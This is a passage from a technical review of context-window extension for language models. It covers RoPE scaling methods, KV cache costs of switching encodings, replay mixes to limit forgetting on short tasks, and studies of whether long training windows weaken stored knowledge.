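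| New window | RoPE base | Similarity before training | Similarity after | KL before (×10⁻⁵) | KL after (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| 128K | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262K (Gradient AI) | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

Before further training, the model departs more from the original as the base grows. Training reverses much of this drift. At a base of 100 million, similarity recovers from 0.83 to 0.94, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to 1, and the KL divergence falls by three-quarters. At 20 million, training closes only three-eighths of the similarity gap, though that gap was smaller to begin with.

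Some of the remaining drift may come from training on new data, which changes the weights and would lower similarity even if the rotations stayed the same. This could be why the models' similarity scores are closer together after training (0.91 to 0.95) than before (0.76 to 0.92).

Dong and colleagues also try to prove that larger bases change attention scores more, but their proof is weaker evidence than their measurements. It sets an upper limit on the change by adding a term for the old base to a term for the new one. The term they calculate rises from 1.3 million at a base of 500,000 to 2.3 million at 500 million. But the limit is well above zero even when the two bases are identical and the scores don't change, so a rising limit doesn't prove that the actual change rises.

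### Drift and lost knowledge scores

To see whether drift goes with worse performance, Dong and colleagues compared similarity with MMLU scores in 15 extended versions of Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. The correlation was about 0.95 across the published values. The most informative comparison is among eight models that they trained on 256 million tokens each, in sequences of 32K tokens, varying only the position scaling. The original model scored 64.8 on MMLU.

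| Position scaling | Similarity | MMLU | Share of original MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 5 million | 0.943 | 62.2 | 96.0% |
| Base 50 million | 0.934 | 62.0 | 95.7% |
| Base 500 million | 0.924 | 60.9 | 94.0% |
| Base 5 billion | 0.915 | 60.4 | 93.2% |
| Base 50 billion | 0.908 | 59.8 | 92.3% |
| Base 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.856 | 56.5 | 87.2% |
| Interpolation by 4 | 0.917 | 60.9 | 94.0% |
| Interpolation by 16 | 0.862 | 56.1 | 86.6% |

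From 5 million to 50 billion, each tenfold increase in the base lowers the MMLU score by about 0.6 points on average. Interpolation is more disruptive for the window it provides. Extending the window from 8K to 32K requires an interpolation factor of 4, which lowers MMLU as much as raising the base to 500 million, a far larger base than that extension needs. Even at a base of 5 × 10²⁰, where only 10 of the 64 dimension pairs complete a full rotation within 8,192 tokens, the model keeps most of its score.

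These percentages understate the losses, because a model that only guessed would still get 39% of Llama-3-8B's score. The model with the largest base kept 87% of that score, but only 79% of its margin above guessing.

A correlation across models doesn't prove that drift causes the loss, because several things vary at once in the full set of 15. For instance, one series of models went from 16K to 128K in four stages, with another 256 million tokens of training at each stage, so the models with the longest windows also had the most training. That extra training could have lowered MMLU through forgetting and lowered similarity by moving the weights.

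Comparing the eight matched models removes that problem and gives good evidence that the scaling itself affects both measures, but it doesn't show that the drift causes the drop in MMLU scores. Similarity is an average over all layers and positions, and a few internal differences may cause most of the loss while others are harmless. Two models with similarities of 0.900 and 0.901 kept 91% and 88% of their original MMLU scores. A better test is to push the hidden states back towards the original model's and see whether the scores recover, which is roughly what the distillation method of Dong and colleagues does.

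The matched set also lacks a control run at the original base, so we cannot tell how much of even the mildest setting's 2.6-point MMLU loss came from the scaling and how much came from the training on long text.

### Separate scaling for short and long inputs

If scaled rotations disturb short inputs, one remedy is to use them only on long inputs. *LongRoPE* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with two sets of scale factors. Its method searches for a separate factor for each pair of dimensions, and it can leave the first few tokens unscaled because they tend to receive a lot of attention.

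A fourfold extension has about 4 × 10¹⁶⁷ possible settings, so Ding and colleagues used an evolutionary search. It starts from the factors used by position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, makes random changes, keeps the versions with the lowest perplexity, and repeats. It requires slower pairs to have factors at least as large as those of faster pairs. Without training, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 11.34 on books at 16K with the factors the search found for each pair, compared with 20.49 with position interpolation.

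For the longest windows, the method trains the model at 256K and then searches again for factors that reach 2,048K without more training. Another search on the 256K model finds milder factors for 4K and 8K, which the software uses at inference whenever the input is shorter than 8K. Ding and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the original models on standard short benchmarks.

A later test by many of the same researchers was less favourable. In *LongRoPE2*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended Phi-3-mini from a native window they give as 2,048 tokens to 128K. After training, MMLU scores fell by 3.52 points with LongRoPE, 4.34 with an NTK-based method and 7.56 with YaRN. They conclude that LongRoPE's short factors don't fully solve the problem. A likely reason is that the weights have by then adapted to the long factors, so returning to milder rotations no longer restores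 the original model.

YaRN's loss on short tasks is surprising because YaRN is the method that leaves the fastest-rotating pairs unchanged. Evidently, preserving local word order is not enough to protect short tasks. Part of the loss may come from YaRN's multiplier on attention scores, which is almost exactly 2 for a 64-fold extension and applies to short inputs as well as long ones.

### Training one model with two encodings

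LongRoPE2 makes one change for long inputs and another for short ones. For long inputs, it scales more of the pairs. Under the usual theory, only pairs that cannot complete a circle within the native window need full scaling, which in Llama-3-8B means pair 35 onwards. Shang and colleagues argue that the boundary should come earlier, because ordinary text seldom links tokens thousands of positions apart, so the slow pairs get less useful training than the window length suggests.

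Another evolutionary search locates the boundary, guided by a more specific test. The test puts a short fact at the start of a long text made from books and a request for it at the end, then measures perplexity only on the words of the answer. The search moved the boundary from pair 35 to pair 30 in Llama-3-8B and from 31 to 25 in Phi-3-mini. The factors it found were slightly larger than the ratio of the new window to the old.

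Stronger scaling of more pairs would normally be bad news for short inputs. The second change, mixed training, is meant to prevent this. Each training run combines two kinds of sequence:

- Long documents fill the whole target length, and the model processes them with the scaled rotations.
- Short documents are packed together to the same length, but the model processes them with the original rotations, and a mask stops tokens in one document from attending to another.

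Both kinds update the same weights, so the model learns to work with either encoding. At inference, the software uses the original rotations if the input fits the native window and the scaled ones if it doesn't. LongRoPE instead sets its short factors after training, so the weights cannot adjust to them.

Shang and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B to 128K with 10 billion training tokens and kept over 98.5% of its short-context performance. On an average score of 66, a loss of 1.5% is about one point. Theirs was the only scaling method they tested that kept more than 97% across both models. The light long-text training described earlier left Llama-3-8B with 91% of its short-task average at the same window, but it used a tenth of the tokens and was evaluated on different tests.

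The 98.5% reflects both that short inputs keep their original angles and that short documents in the training mix limit forgetting, whatever encoding they use. The comparison of bases by Gao and colleagues suggests that the short documents could account for much of the result, since their models kept nearly all of their short-context performance with one scaled encoding for inputs of every length.

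### What switching costs in use

Using two encodings complicates text generation. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole input for every new token. As Li explains, software usually stores the keys after rotating them, which works while the encoding is fixed. When the scaling changes, the stored keys have the old angles while new queries have the new ones, so the encoded distances between them are wrong.

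This can happen in the middle of an answer. If a Llama-3-8B model extended with LongRoPE2 receives an 8,000-token prompt and writes a 500-token reply, it begins with the original rotations and passes the 8,192-token limit after the first 192 tokens of the reply.

One of Li's solutions is to store the keys unrotated and rotate them again when the scaling changes. This makes the angles consistent, but it doesn't exactly reproduce a run that used the new encoding from the start, because beyond the first layer the stored keys and values depend on attention that the model calculated with the old angles. An exact switch requires processing the whole text again, which at that point takes about as much computation as reading a new 8K prompt.

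A model with two encodings has to reprocess the earlier text once per conversation, when it crosses the limit. Methods that adjust the scale continuously would have to do this for every token beyond the native window to keep the angles correct. A server that saves the processed form of a common opening, such as a standard set of instructions, would also need one copy for short inputs and another for long ones. A single fixed scale avoids these problems, though Qwen's developers warn that it may reduce performance on shorter texts.

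Switching also protects only inputs whose total length is short. If a user asks a simple arithmetic question at the end of a 100,000-token conversation, the model processes it with the scaled rotations, even though the question is only a few dozen tokens long.

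## Forgetting during further training, and how short text limits it

Training on long sequences helps a model adapt to its new position encoding, but it can also erase abilities the model already had. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, and each training step adjusts those weights to better predict the current batch of text. If the batch contains no arithmetic, the training objective does nothing to preserve the model's ability to do arithmetic. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes text like the original training data into the new data.

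A short calculation shows how replay works. Suppose a share r of the training tokens comes from short text and the rest from long text. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on short text, meaning the direction of change in the weights that raises this loss fastest, and let g_l be the gradient on long text. A small training step of size η then changes the loss on short text by approximately

−η · [r · |g_s|² + (1 − r) · (g_s · g_l)]

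The first term in the brackets comes from replay and always lowers the loss on short text. The second comes from the long text. Its dot product is positive when the two gradients broadly agree, and training on long text then also lowers the loss on short text. When they conflict, training on long text raises that loss, and without replay (r = 0) there is no term to offset the increase. Forgetting usually makes |g_s| larger, which strengthens the replay term, so the loss tends to level off. Real optimizers rescale the gradients, so the formula is only a guide.

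Tu and colleagues warn that continued pretraining on new data alone may weaken a model's general ability. They treat replay of earlier data as part of mid-training, which also continues from the pretraining learning rate.

### Short-task scores as training proceeds

Dong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on long text at 32K and tested checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along the way on MMLU, HumanEval, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Scores first recovered from the change of base, usually within 32 steps, or about 65 million tokens, and then declined gradually as training went on. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting.

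Gao and colleagues saw a different pattern in ProLong, which they trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens at 64K and then 20 billion at 512K. The average score on their five short tasks fell at first and gradually recovered, then fell and recovered again after the move to 512K.

Shorter runs on nearly the same data show roughly how large these swings are. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 69.8 on the five tasks. It averaged 67.7 after training on 5 billion tokens at 64K. A model that had already completed the 64K stage averaged 68.6 after training on 5 billion tokens at 512K.

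After supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a public set of conversations, the finished ProLong averaged 69.4. It scored well below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both GSM8K (58.9 against 68.5) and MMLU (64.6 against 67.0). Most of the difference comes from the fine-tuning rather than from training on long text. When Gao and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same fine-tuning without extending its context window, it scored 60.7 on GSM8K and 65.1 on MMLU, only 1.8 and 0.5 points above ProLong.

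The two training runs differed in almost every setting:

| | LongReD's run | ProLong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Long text | SlimPajama, mostly web pages | Code repositories and books |
| Share of short text | None | 37% |
| Sequence length | 32K | 64K, then 512K |
| RoPE base | 20 million | 8 million, then 128 million |
| Tokens per step | About 2 million | 4 million, then 8 million |
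| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ throughout | Up to 10⁻⁵, then down to 10⁻⁶, in each stage |
| Total tokens | About 1 billion | 40 billion |

The training data is the explanation with the best evidence. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, which averages 66.0 on short-context tasks, on two different mixes of 5 billion tokens with identical settings. One mix was their own, and the other was a SlimPajama mix that Fu and colleagues published in 2024, in which long documents supply about 70% of the tokens. The model averaged 64.1 after the SlimPajama mix and 65.5 after Gao and colleagues' mix, so the better data removed about three-quarters of the loss. The exact fraction is uncertain because Gao and colleagues elsewhere report 63.5 for the SlimPajama mix. Their own mix also gave better long-context performance (54.6 against 51.8).

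The number of training tokens may matter too. ProLong's learning rate was still rising for the first 2 billion tokens, twice as many as the whole LongReD run used. The LongReD run may have ended during a dip from which the model would later have recovered. But more training on the same data might not have been enough. Llama-3-8B was still about two points down after 5 billion tokens of the SlimPajama mix, and the larger OLMo 3 lost eight points in mathematics over 100 billion tokens.

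The effect of learning rate is harder to assess. Dong and colleagues used a constant rate twice ProLong's peak. Qiao and colleagues show that a constant rate can lower a checkpoint's measured performance. Their constant-rate models predicted text less well than models whose rate had decayed, even for words that depend only on nearby text. Averaging the weights of the last four checkpoints removed most of the difference. Some of ProLong's recovery in each stage may therefore come from its falling learning rate rather than from relearning.

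The drop at 512K has several possible causes, because Gao and colleagues changed several settings at once. They made the longest sequences eight times longer, raised the RoPE base sixteenfold, doubled the number of tokens per step and reset the learning rate schedule, so the rate rose again to ten times its previous final value. The exact RoPE base seems to matter little, since values from 64 million to 256 million gave short-task averages within 0.3 points of each other. Gao and colleagues did not test the other changes separately on short tasks.

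### Budgets of 100 billion tokens or more

Recent work supports training for much longer to improve long-context performance, but provides little evidence about forgetting. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the context window of Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B from 32K to 64K by training it on 200 billion tokens. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. A quarter of the training data was short text with the same distribution as the original pretraining data, which is replay in the strict sense.

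Liang and colleagues briefly applied supervised fine-tuning to each checkpoint before testing it. Scores on RULER's question-answering tasks rose from 68.68 to a peak of 79.44 at 100 billion tokens. Two other long-context tests improved little after 50 billion. The ordinary needle-in-a-haystack score had reached 100% by 50 billion, but perplexity on the answer, a finer measure, kept improving until about 150 billion.

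Liang and colleagues report no scores on MMLU, GSM8K or similar tests. They used a low, constant learning rate and the short text partly to limit forgetting, but did not measure whether these worked. Some of their needle inputs are only 1K tokens long, but finding a planted sentence does not test recalled knowledge or arithmetic.

Their study of attention heads offers indirect evidence. They ranked the heads by how often they copy the right word from the planted sentence, and compared the top 30 at successive checkpoints. Of those 30, 24 stayed the same between the start and 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 stayed the same between later checkpoints. Training mostly strengthened heads that already copied the right word. It is unknown whether short-task skills are equally stable inside the model.

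Qiao and colleagues studied budgets more systematically, with 109 combinations of model size, short pretraining and long training. Their models had 31 million to 821 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They fitted a formula to long-context perplexity (LongPPL):

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^(β_s) + B_l/D_l^(β_l) + C

Here N is the number of parameters, D_s the number of tokens in short pretraining and D_l the number in long training. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted log(LongPPL) in larger ones with an average error below 2%.

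With a constant learning rate and averaged checkpoints, β_l is about 0.225, so doubling the amount of long training shrinks the long-training term by about 14%. For the largest model, going from 41 billion to 99 billion tokens should lower LongPPL by about 4%. More short pretraining also lowers LongPPL, through the separate D_s term. The formula can't predict forgetting, because it describes only performance on long text.

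Qiao and colleagues also report ShortPPL, which is easy to mistake for a short-task score but is computed on long documents. ShortPPL and LongPPL use the same government reports, almost all cut to 32,768 tokens. A reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicts each token once from the full preceding text and once from a local stretch of up to 4,096 tokens. LongPPL covers the roughly 1.4% of tokens that the reference model predicts much better from the full text, and ShortPPL covers the roughly 25% that it predicts better from the local stretch. Both leave out tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text.

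ShortPPL improved throughout the longest run, which went to about 100 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the model did not become worse at ordinary prediction in this kind of document. LongPPL improved 3.35 times as fast as ShortPPL near the start of the run and 2.2 times as fast by the end.

The ShortPPL result doesn't show that the model kept its performance on short tasks. The tokens it scores as short sit inside inputs of about 32K tokens, so ShortPPL never tests the model on a short input. Government reports also contain little of the math and code that GSM8K and HumanEval test, and a model could get better at predicting official prose while losing the ability to write a program. The training data may also have limited forgetting, since documents shorter than 32K tokens made up about 65% of it.

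### How much short text to include

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 5-billion-token mixes with different shares of long text. The long text came from books and code repositories, and the short text came from their own blend, ShortMix. The average score on short tasks fell steadily as the share of long text rose.

Too much long text also hurt performance on long tasks, where the average score peaked at 60% long text and then fell. Perplexity on long books kept improving up to 100%, so a developer relying on perplexity would have chosen the wrong mix. The harm appeared only after supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on mostly long text did well at recalling facts from the input and answering questions from retrieved passages before fine-tuning, but did much worse on both afterward. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model specialized in long text is a poor starting point for general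 instruction training.

The chosen mix of 60% long and 40% short text gave the best results on long tasks but lowered scores on short ones by about half a point.

A similar ratio hurt short-task performance more in OLMo 3. Ettinger and colleagues found that a mix with 66% long text lowered it by 2.5 points, compared with 0.8 points for a mix with 34%. Their final models used roughly 34% long text and still lost five to eight points in mathematics.

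Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*. They extended the context window of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, from 32K to 128K using 5 billion tokens. Their long data were questions about 32- to 50-page PDFs, given to the model as page images. They replaced 0% to 80% of this data with short image-and-text instruction data.

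With no short data, the average on six short tests fell from 66.47 to 65.48, while the long-document score rose from 50.59 to 57.70. With 20% short data, the short average was 66.53, slightly above the original, and the long-document score was 55.57. With 40%, the short average was 66.14 and the long-document score was 57.01. Wang and colleagues chose no short data because they wanted the best long-document score, and they recommend 40% when short tasks matter more.

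Some scores fell by more than the one-point average. The score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 53.00 to 49.33, and OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, fell from 88.10 to 85.50. A 3.9-point gain on RealWorldQA, a test on everyday photographs, offset much of this. Without that test, the average loss is two points. The long-document results are also uneven, since the model did better with 40% short data than with 20%. Small differences between these mixes may be noise.

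Wang and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format of their long data protected the model's short-context performance. Each example requires the model to read an instruction and give an answer, as short tasks do, whereas a long book only trains it to continue the text. If so, the gradients from long and short data in the formula above would point in similar directions more often. The explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same short tests on a model trained on long documents in another format.

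### Why the kind of short text matters

Replay works best when it resembles what the model originally learned from. Outside developers usually can't get that data, so they have to choose a substitute. Gao and colleagues compared four substitutes, keeping the long text and the 60:40 ratio the same:

| Short text (40% of the mix) | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge | Short average | Long average |
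|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 66.5 | 44.7 | 82.1 | 77.1 | 59.4 | 66.0 | – |
| SlimPajama | 63.0 | 41.9 | 81.2 | 76.2 | 58.5 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 62.6 | 39.4 | 81.0 | 74.4 | 57.7 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 65.6 | 39.4 | 82.0 | 77.4 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 52.0 |
| ShortMix | 65.3 | 46.6 | 81.6 | 76.2 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |

FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and its makers intended it to help with knowledge tests such as MMLU. Used alone, it gave the lowest MMLU score of the four. DCLM-Baseline, another filtered web collection, preserved every score except GSM8K, which fell by more than five points.

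ShortMix was the only option that raised the GSM8K score. Half of it is web text, split evenly between FineWeb-Edu and the broader FineWeb. The other half is equal parts Wikipedia, StackExchange, arXiv papers, mathematical web pages and instruction examples. The mathematical pages and instruction examples probably explain much of the improvement, but Gao and colleagues did not test this by removing them one at a time.

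ShortMix's lead on short tasks also depends on GSM8K. Across the other four tests, DCLM-Baseline averages 71.2 and ShortMix 70.3. A developer who cares mainly about knowledge and common sense might prefer DCLM-Baseline, or add mathematics to it, as Gao and colleagues suggest.

Document length doesn't explain the differences. About 7% of the documents in both ShortMix and SlimPajama are longer than 8K tokens, yet the short-task average stayed 1.3 points higher with ShortMix. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline both contain very few documents that long, yet their short-task results differ by 1.8 points.

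The choice of long text also affects short-task performance. With 40% ShortMix throughout, using only arXiv papers as the long text gave a short-task average of 67.5, higher than the original model's, while using only books gave 65.5. That difference is larger than the one between SlimPajama and ShortMix. But on long tasks, arXiv papers gave a lower average than an equal mix of books and code (51.4 versus 54.6).

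How developers pack the short text has a smaller effect. Gao and colleagues joined short documents into 64K-token sequences and blocked attention between them. Without this restriction, the short-task average was 64.9 instead of 65.5.

### When short text made scores worse

Dong and colleagues first tested replay by replacing half of the long text with sequences of 8K tokens. Llama-3-8B scored higher on all four tests they report than it did after training on long text alone. MMLU rose by 0.5 points, HumanEval by 2.4, TriviaQA by 2.2 and PIQA by 4.1. The HumanEval gain is four problems, only about an eighth of the loss on that test.

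They then tried a more elaborate mix as a baseline for their distillation method. Half of the tokens were long text, three-eighths were selected short text in pieces of 1,024 tokens, and one-eighth was SlimPajama text in 8K sequences. The short text included educational web pages, mathematics, code, Wikipedia and instruction examples. The proportions listed in their appendix add up to 1.86 instead of 1, so nobody can reproduce the mix exactly from the paper.

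After this training, the average for reading comprehension fell from 63.78 to 34.65. Most of the fall comes from the near-zero scores on SQuAD v2 and DROP already mentioned, and the same collapse occurred in all three extended versions of Llama-3-8B:

| Reading test | Original | 32K, larger base | 32K, interpolation | 128K, larger base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 72.06 | 0.89 | 7.53 | 1.08 |
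| DROP | 53.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| QuAC | 35.65 | 16.97 | 21.43 | 18.41 |
| TriviaQA | 75.42 | 72.60 | 72.55 | 74.06 |
| BoolQ | 82.60 | 82.60 | 81.44 | 82.66 |

The pattern appears three times, so it is unlikely to be random variation, and a change in output format is a more likely explanation. The tests whose scores collapsed ask for a short free-form answer based on a passage or a conversation about one.

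All five tests use F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. A 50-word reply containing a correct three-word answer would still score about 11 out of 100. Scores below 1 therefore suggest that the model usually wrote nothing, stopped too early or wrote something unrelated, rather than giving correct but wordy answers.

The 128K version had a similar failure on MBPP, a coding test, where its score fell from 48.28 to 6.12. Its HumanEval score, however, was higher than after training on long text alone. Only the MBPP prompts included worked examples, so mixed training may have changed how the model responds to certain prompt layouts.

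The training objective is probably part of the cause. In their own method, Dong and colleagues used the same data but trained the model to match the original model's internal states on the short text instead of predicting the next token. The reading average stayed at 62.84 for the 32K version, so the presence of the short text alone does not explain the collapse. Training the model to predict that text in 1,024-token pieces, with instruction examples mixed in, could have changed how it begins or ends answers. This is a guess, because Dong and colleagues do not explain the collapse or show the model's outputs.

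Mistral-7B-v0.3 did not collapse under the same recipe. It scored 53.92 on SQuAD v2 and 35.73 on DROP, close to its scores after training on long text alone. Dong and colleagues' summary table swaps Mistral's reading and commonsense averages. Mistral's individual reading scores average 61.86 before extension, 53.07 after long text alone and 52.74 after the mix.

Wang and colleagues reversed a failure of this kind by fine-tuning. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to transcribe whole documents, its score for answering questions about long documents fell from 50.59 to 33.17. After they fine-tuned it on 5 billion tokens of instruction data, the score rose to 53.84. The transcription training had probably disrupted the model's ability to answer questions more than its ability to read. The mixed-data Llama models might also have recovered, but Dong and colleagues did not fine-tune them.

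### Choosing a mix

Across these studies, the share of long text is a poor guide to how much a model loses on short tasks:

| Starting model | Share of long text | Change in short-task average (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 34% | −0.8 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 | 66% | −2.5 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | −0.5 | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60% | −2.1 | Gao and colleagues |
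| Llama-3-8B | 50% | −9.3 | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | −4.2 | Dong and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60% | −0.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | −1.0 | Wang and colleagues |

The averages come from different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Within the OLMo 3 and Qwen rows, a smaller share of long text meant a smaller loss, as it did in Gao and colleagues' sweep. A developer with no other information should therefore include some short text. About 40% is a reasonable first trial because it worked for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though it was too little for OLMo 3.

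Developers should choose the content of the short text as carefully as the amount. The text should cover the skills they want the model to keep, including mathematics and code, and come from the original training data where possible. The tests should cover those skills too. Dong and colleagues' first replay experiment used four tests, which did not include the three reading tests whose scores later collapsed. When a score collapses, reading some of the model's answers is a quick way to tell whether the model has lost the ability or is only formatting its answers incorrectly.

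Small trial runs can help compare data mixes. Tu and colleagues describe how OLMo 2's developers used brief training runs on small subsets to predict the performance of larger mixes. For context extension, a trial has to run long enough to get past the initial dip and let the learning rate fall. It should also include supervised fine-tuning, because Gao and colleagues would have favoured more long text for some tasks if they had tested only before fine-tuning.

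Ratios don't transfer partly because developers define long text differently, so a figure such as "60% long" can describe very different training data. Gao and colleagues used documents of at least 64K tokens, while Liang and colleagues set the threshold at 32K. In Qiao and colleagues' 32K stage, every training sequence was long, but most of the documents in those sequences were short.

The starting model also matters. Gao and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on the same 60:40 mix for 5 billion tokens each. The base model's GSM8K score rose from 44.7 to 46.6, while the instruction-tuned model's fell from 68.5 to 57.7. The instruction-tuned model had more mathematical skill to lose, and much of it probably came from Meta's instruction data, which Gao and colleagues suspect was heavily engineered for mathematics and knowledge tasks. They could not replay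 this data because it isn't public.

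## Whether long training contexts weaken stored knowledge

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that long training sequences can make a model less likely to store knowledge in the first place, as distinct from forgetting, which destroys abilities it already has. Suppose a novel gives a character's home town in chapter 1 and repeats it in chapter 9. A model trained on short windows of the novel can predict the second mention only from its weights. If the window covers both chapters, the model can copy the town's name from the first mention, so training puts less pressure on it to memorise the fact.

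They call this idea the "Information Abundance Paradox". It predicts that a model trained with plenty of relevant text in its window will do well when a prompt contains useful information, and badly when the prompt contains none or includes false information. They call this pattern "context addiction". They motivate the idea with the comparison of released Phi-3 and OLMo 3 models described earlier, but those models differ in too many ways to test it.

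### What the theory proves

Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a short result about how much a model has to store. They define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that allows an expected error of at most ρ with k tokens of context

Here W is the trained weights and τ is the task, meaning the source that generates the data. I(W; τ) is the mutual information between them, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the task. For any longer context of m tokens, they show that

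I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A longer context never raises the minimum knowledge a model must store in its weights to reach a given accuracy, and it may lower that minimum. This is because a model with a longer window can always ignore the extra text and behave exactly like a model with a shorter one.

This shows only that storing less is possible. The two minimums may be equal, as they would be if the extra text were random words. Training also rewards accurate prediction rather than reaching the minimum, and a network with spare capacity can both memorise a fact and learn to copy it. Whether real models store less therefore has to be tested by experiment.

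### Pretraining on long books

For the main experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch on books from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright texts. They kept only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that a longer window would hold more of the same book. Each model trained on 10 billion tokens, in four passes over a set of 2.5 billion. They tested window lengths doubling from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Models of the same size had the same data, number of training steps and tokens per step. They ran each setting with three to five random seeds.

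The finished models were tested on three groups of tests, with no worked examples in the prompts. The first measured ordinary next-word prediction. The second was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. The third consisted of 11 closed-book multiple-choice tests, which give the model a question and answer options but no supporting text.

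Scores rose at first as the context window grew, then fell. SuperGLUE and the closed-book tests peaked at about 2,048 tokens, and next-word prediction peaked at about 8,192. The turning point was statistically significant for all three groups of tests at all four model sizes, so scores also fell for the larger models tested.

The decline fits the hypothesis, but two details suggest that lost knowledge is not the whole explanation. SuperGLUE fell from the same point as the closed-book tests, although it mostly doesn't test recalled facts. The best window also follows the length of the test inputs:

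| Test | Mean length of an example (tokens) | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (next-word prediction) | 28 | 512 |
| Closed-book multiple choice | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (next-word prediction) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN (next-word prediction) | 504 | 8,192 |

In every row, the best window is roughly 15 to 32 times the mean length. A simpler explanation than weakened stored knowledge is that a model trained at the longest setting gets very little practice on inputs as short as these tests. Only the first 512 tokens of a training window have fewer than 512 tokens before them. They make up all of a 512-token window, a quarter of a 2,048-token window and 1.6% of a 32,768-token window.

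As a control, Uzunoglu and colleagues built "stitched" windows from 512-token pieces of different books, separated by a special token. These windows were as long as the originals but had no useful long-range context. At every window length, the loss on next-word prediction stayed within 0.07 of its value at 512 tokens, with neither the early gain nor the later decline. So neither sequence length alone nor repeating the data four times causes the decline.

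However, the control can't show whether the model loses stored knowledge or just gets less training in predicting text from little relevant context. A stitched window starts a new text every 512 tokens, so the model still gets that training. The control also covers only the 20- and 55-million-parameter models and only next-word prediction, so the closed-book decline has no control.

These models are tiny by current standards, and old books contain little of the science and medicine that some of the closed-book tests cover. Most of the models were also trained at a single window length throughout, rather than having their windows extended. In a smaller test that comes closer to extension, Uzunoglu and colleagues took 259-million-parameter models trained at 512 tokens, rescaled their positions with LongRoPE and trained them on 2.5 billion more tokens at each longer window. Scores rose and fell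 in much the same way as for the other models. But 512 tokens is far shorter than the original window of any model developers extend today.

### Web text and unrelated documents

In *SkyLadder*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens, using the same total number of training tokens for each. Shorter windows generally gave a higher average on nine standard benchmarks. The advantage remained when they removed the position encoding altogether, so unfamiliar or rarely practised positions can't be the main cause of the decline.

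Most web pages are short, so a long window of web text holds many unrelated pages. A model has little to copy from them, and the stored-knowledge hypothesis gives no reason for such a window to do harm. The unrelated text may simply distract the model. Zhu and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models in which each token could attend only to its own document, and others in which the window grew gradually during training. Their averages on the nine benchmarks were:

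| Training method | 8K window | 32K window |
|---|---|---|
| Attention across documents | 52.5 | 50.7 |
| Attention within each document | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Across documents, growing window | 55.2 | 54.3 |
| Within each document, growing window | 54.8 | 54.9 |

With attention across documents, the longer window lowers performance by 1.8 points. Blocking attention between documents reduces the loss to 0.3 points, and adding a growing window removes it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that blocking attention helps partly because it makes most contexts short. In an 8K sequence, fewer than 1% of the resulting contexts reach the full length.

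Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested recall more directly in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens and asked them trivia and search-engine questions with no supporting text. When documents were packed randomly and models could attend across them, the share of exact answers fell from 10.33% at a 2K window to 7.99% at 8K. When attention stayed inside each document, it fell only from 11.60% to 10.99%, so about three-quarters of the loss was associated with attending to unrelated text. The 8K models also had 48 worked examples in the prompt, compared with 12 for the 2K models, which could explain part of either fall.

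Zhao and colleagues then packed related documents together, which puts more relevant information in the window. The hypothesis predicts that this would weaken recall, but recall rose from 10.33% to 11.34% at 2K and from 7.99% to 8.23% at 8K. Because the baseline was randomly packed documents, the benefit of removing distractions may have masked a smaller loss of stored knowledge.

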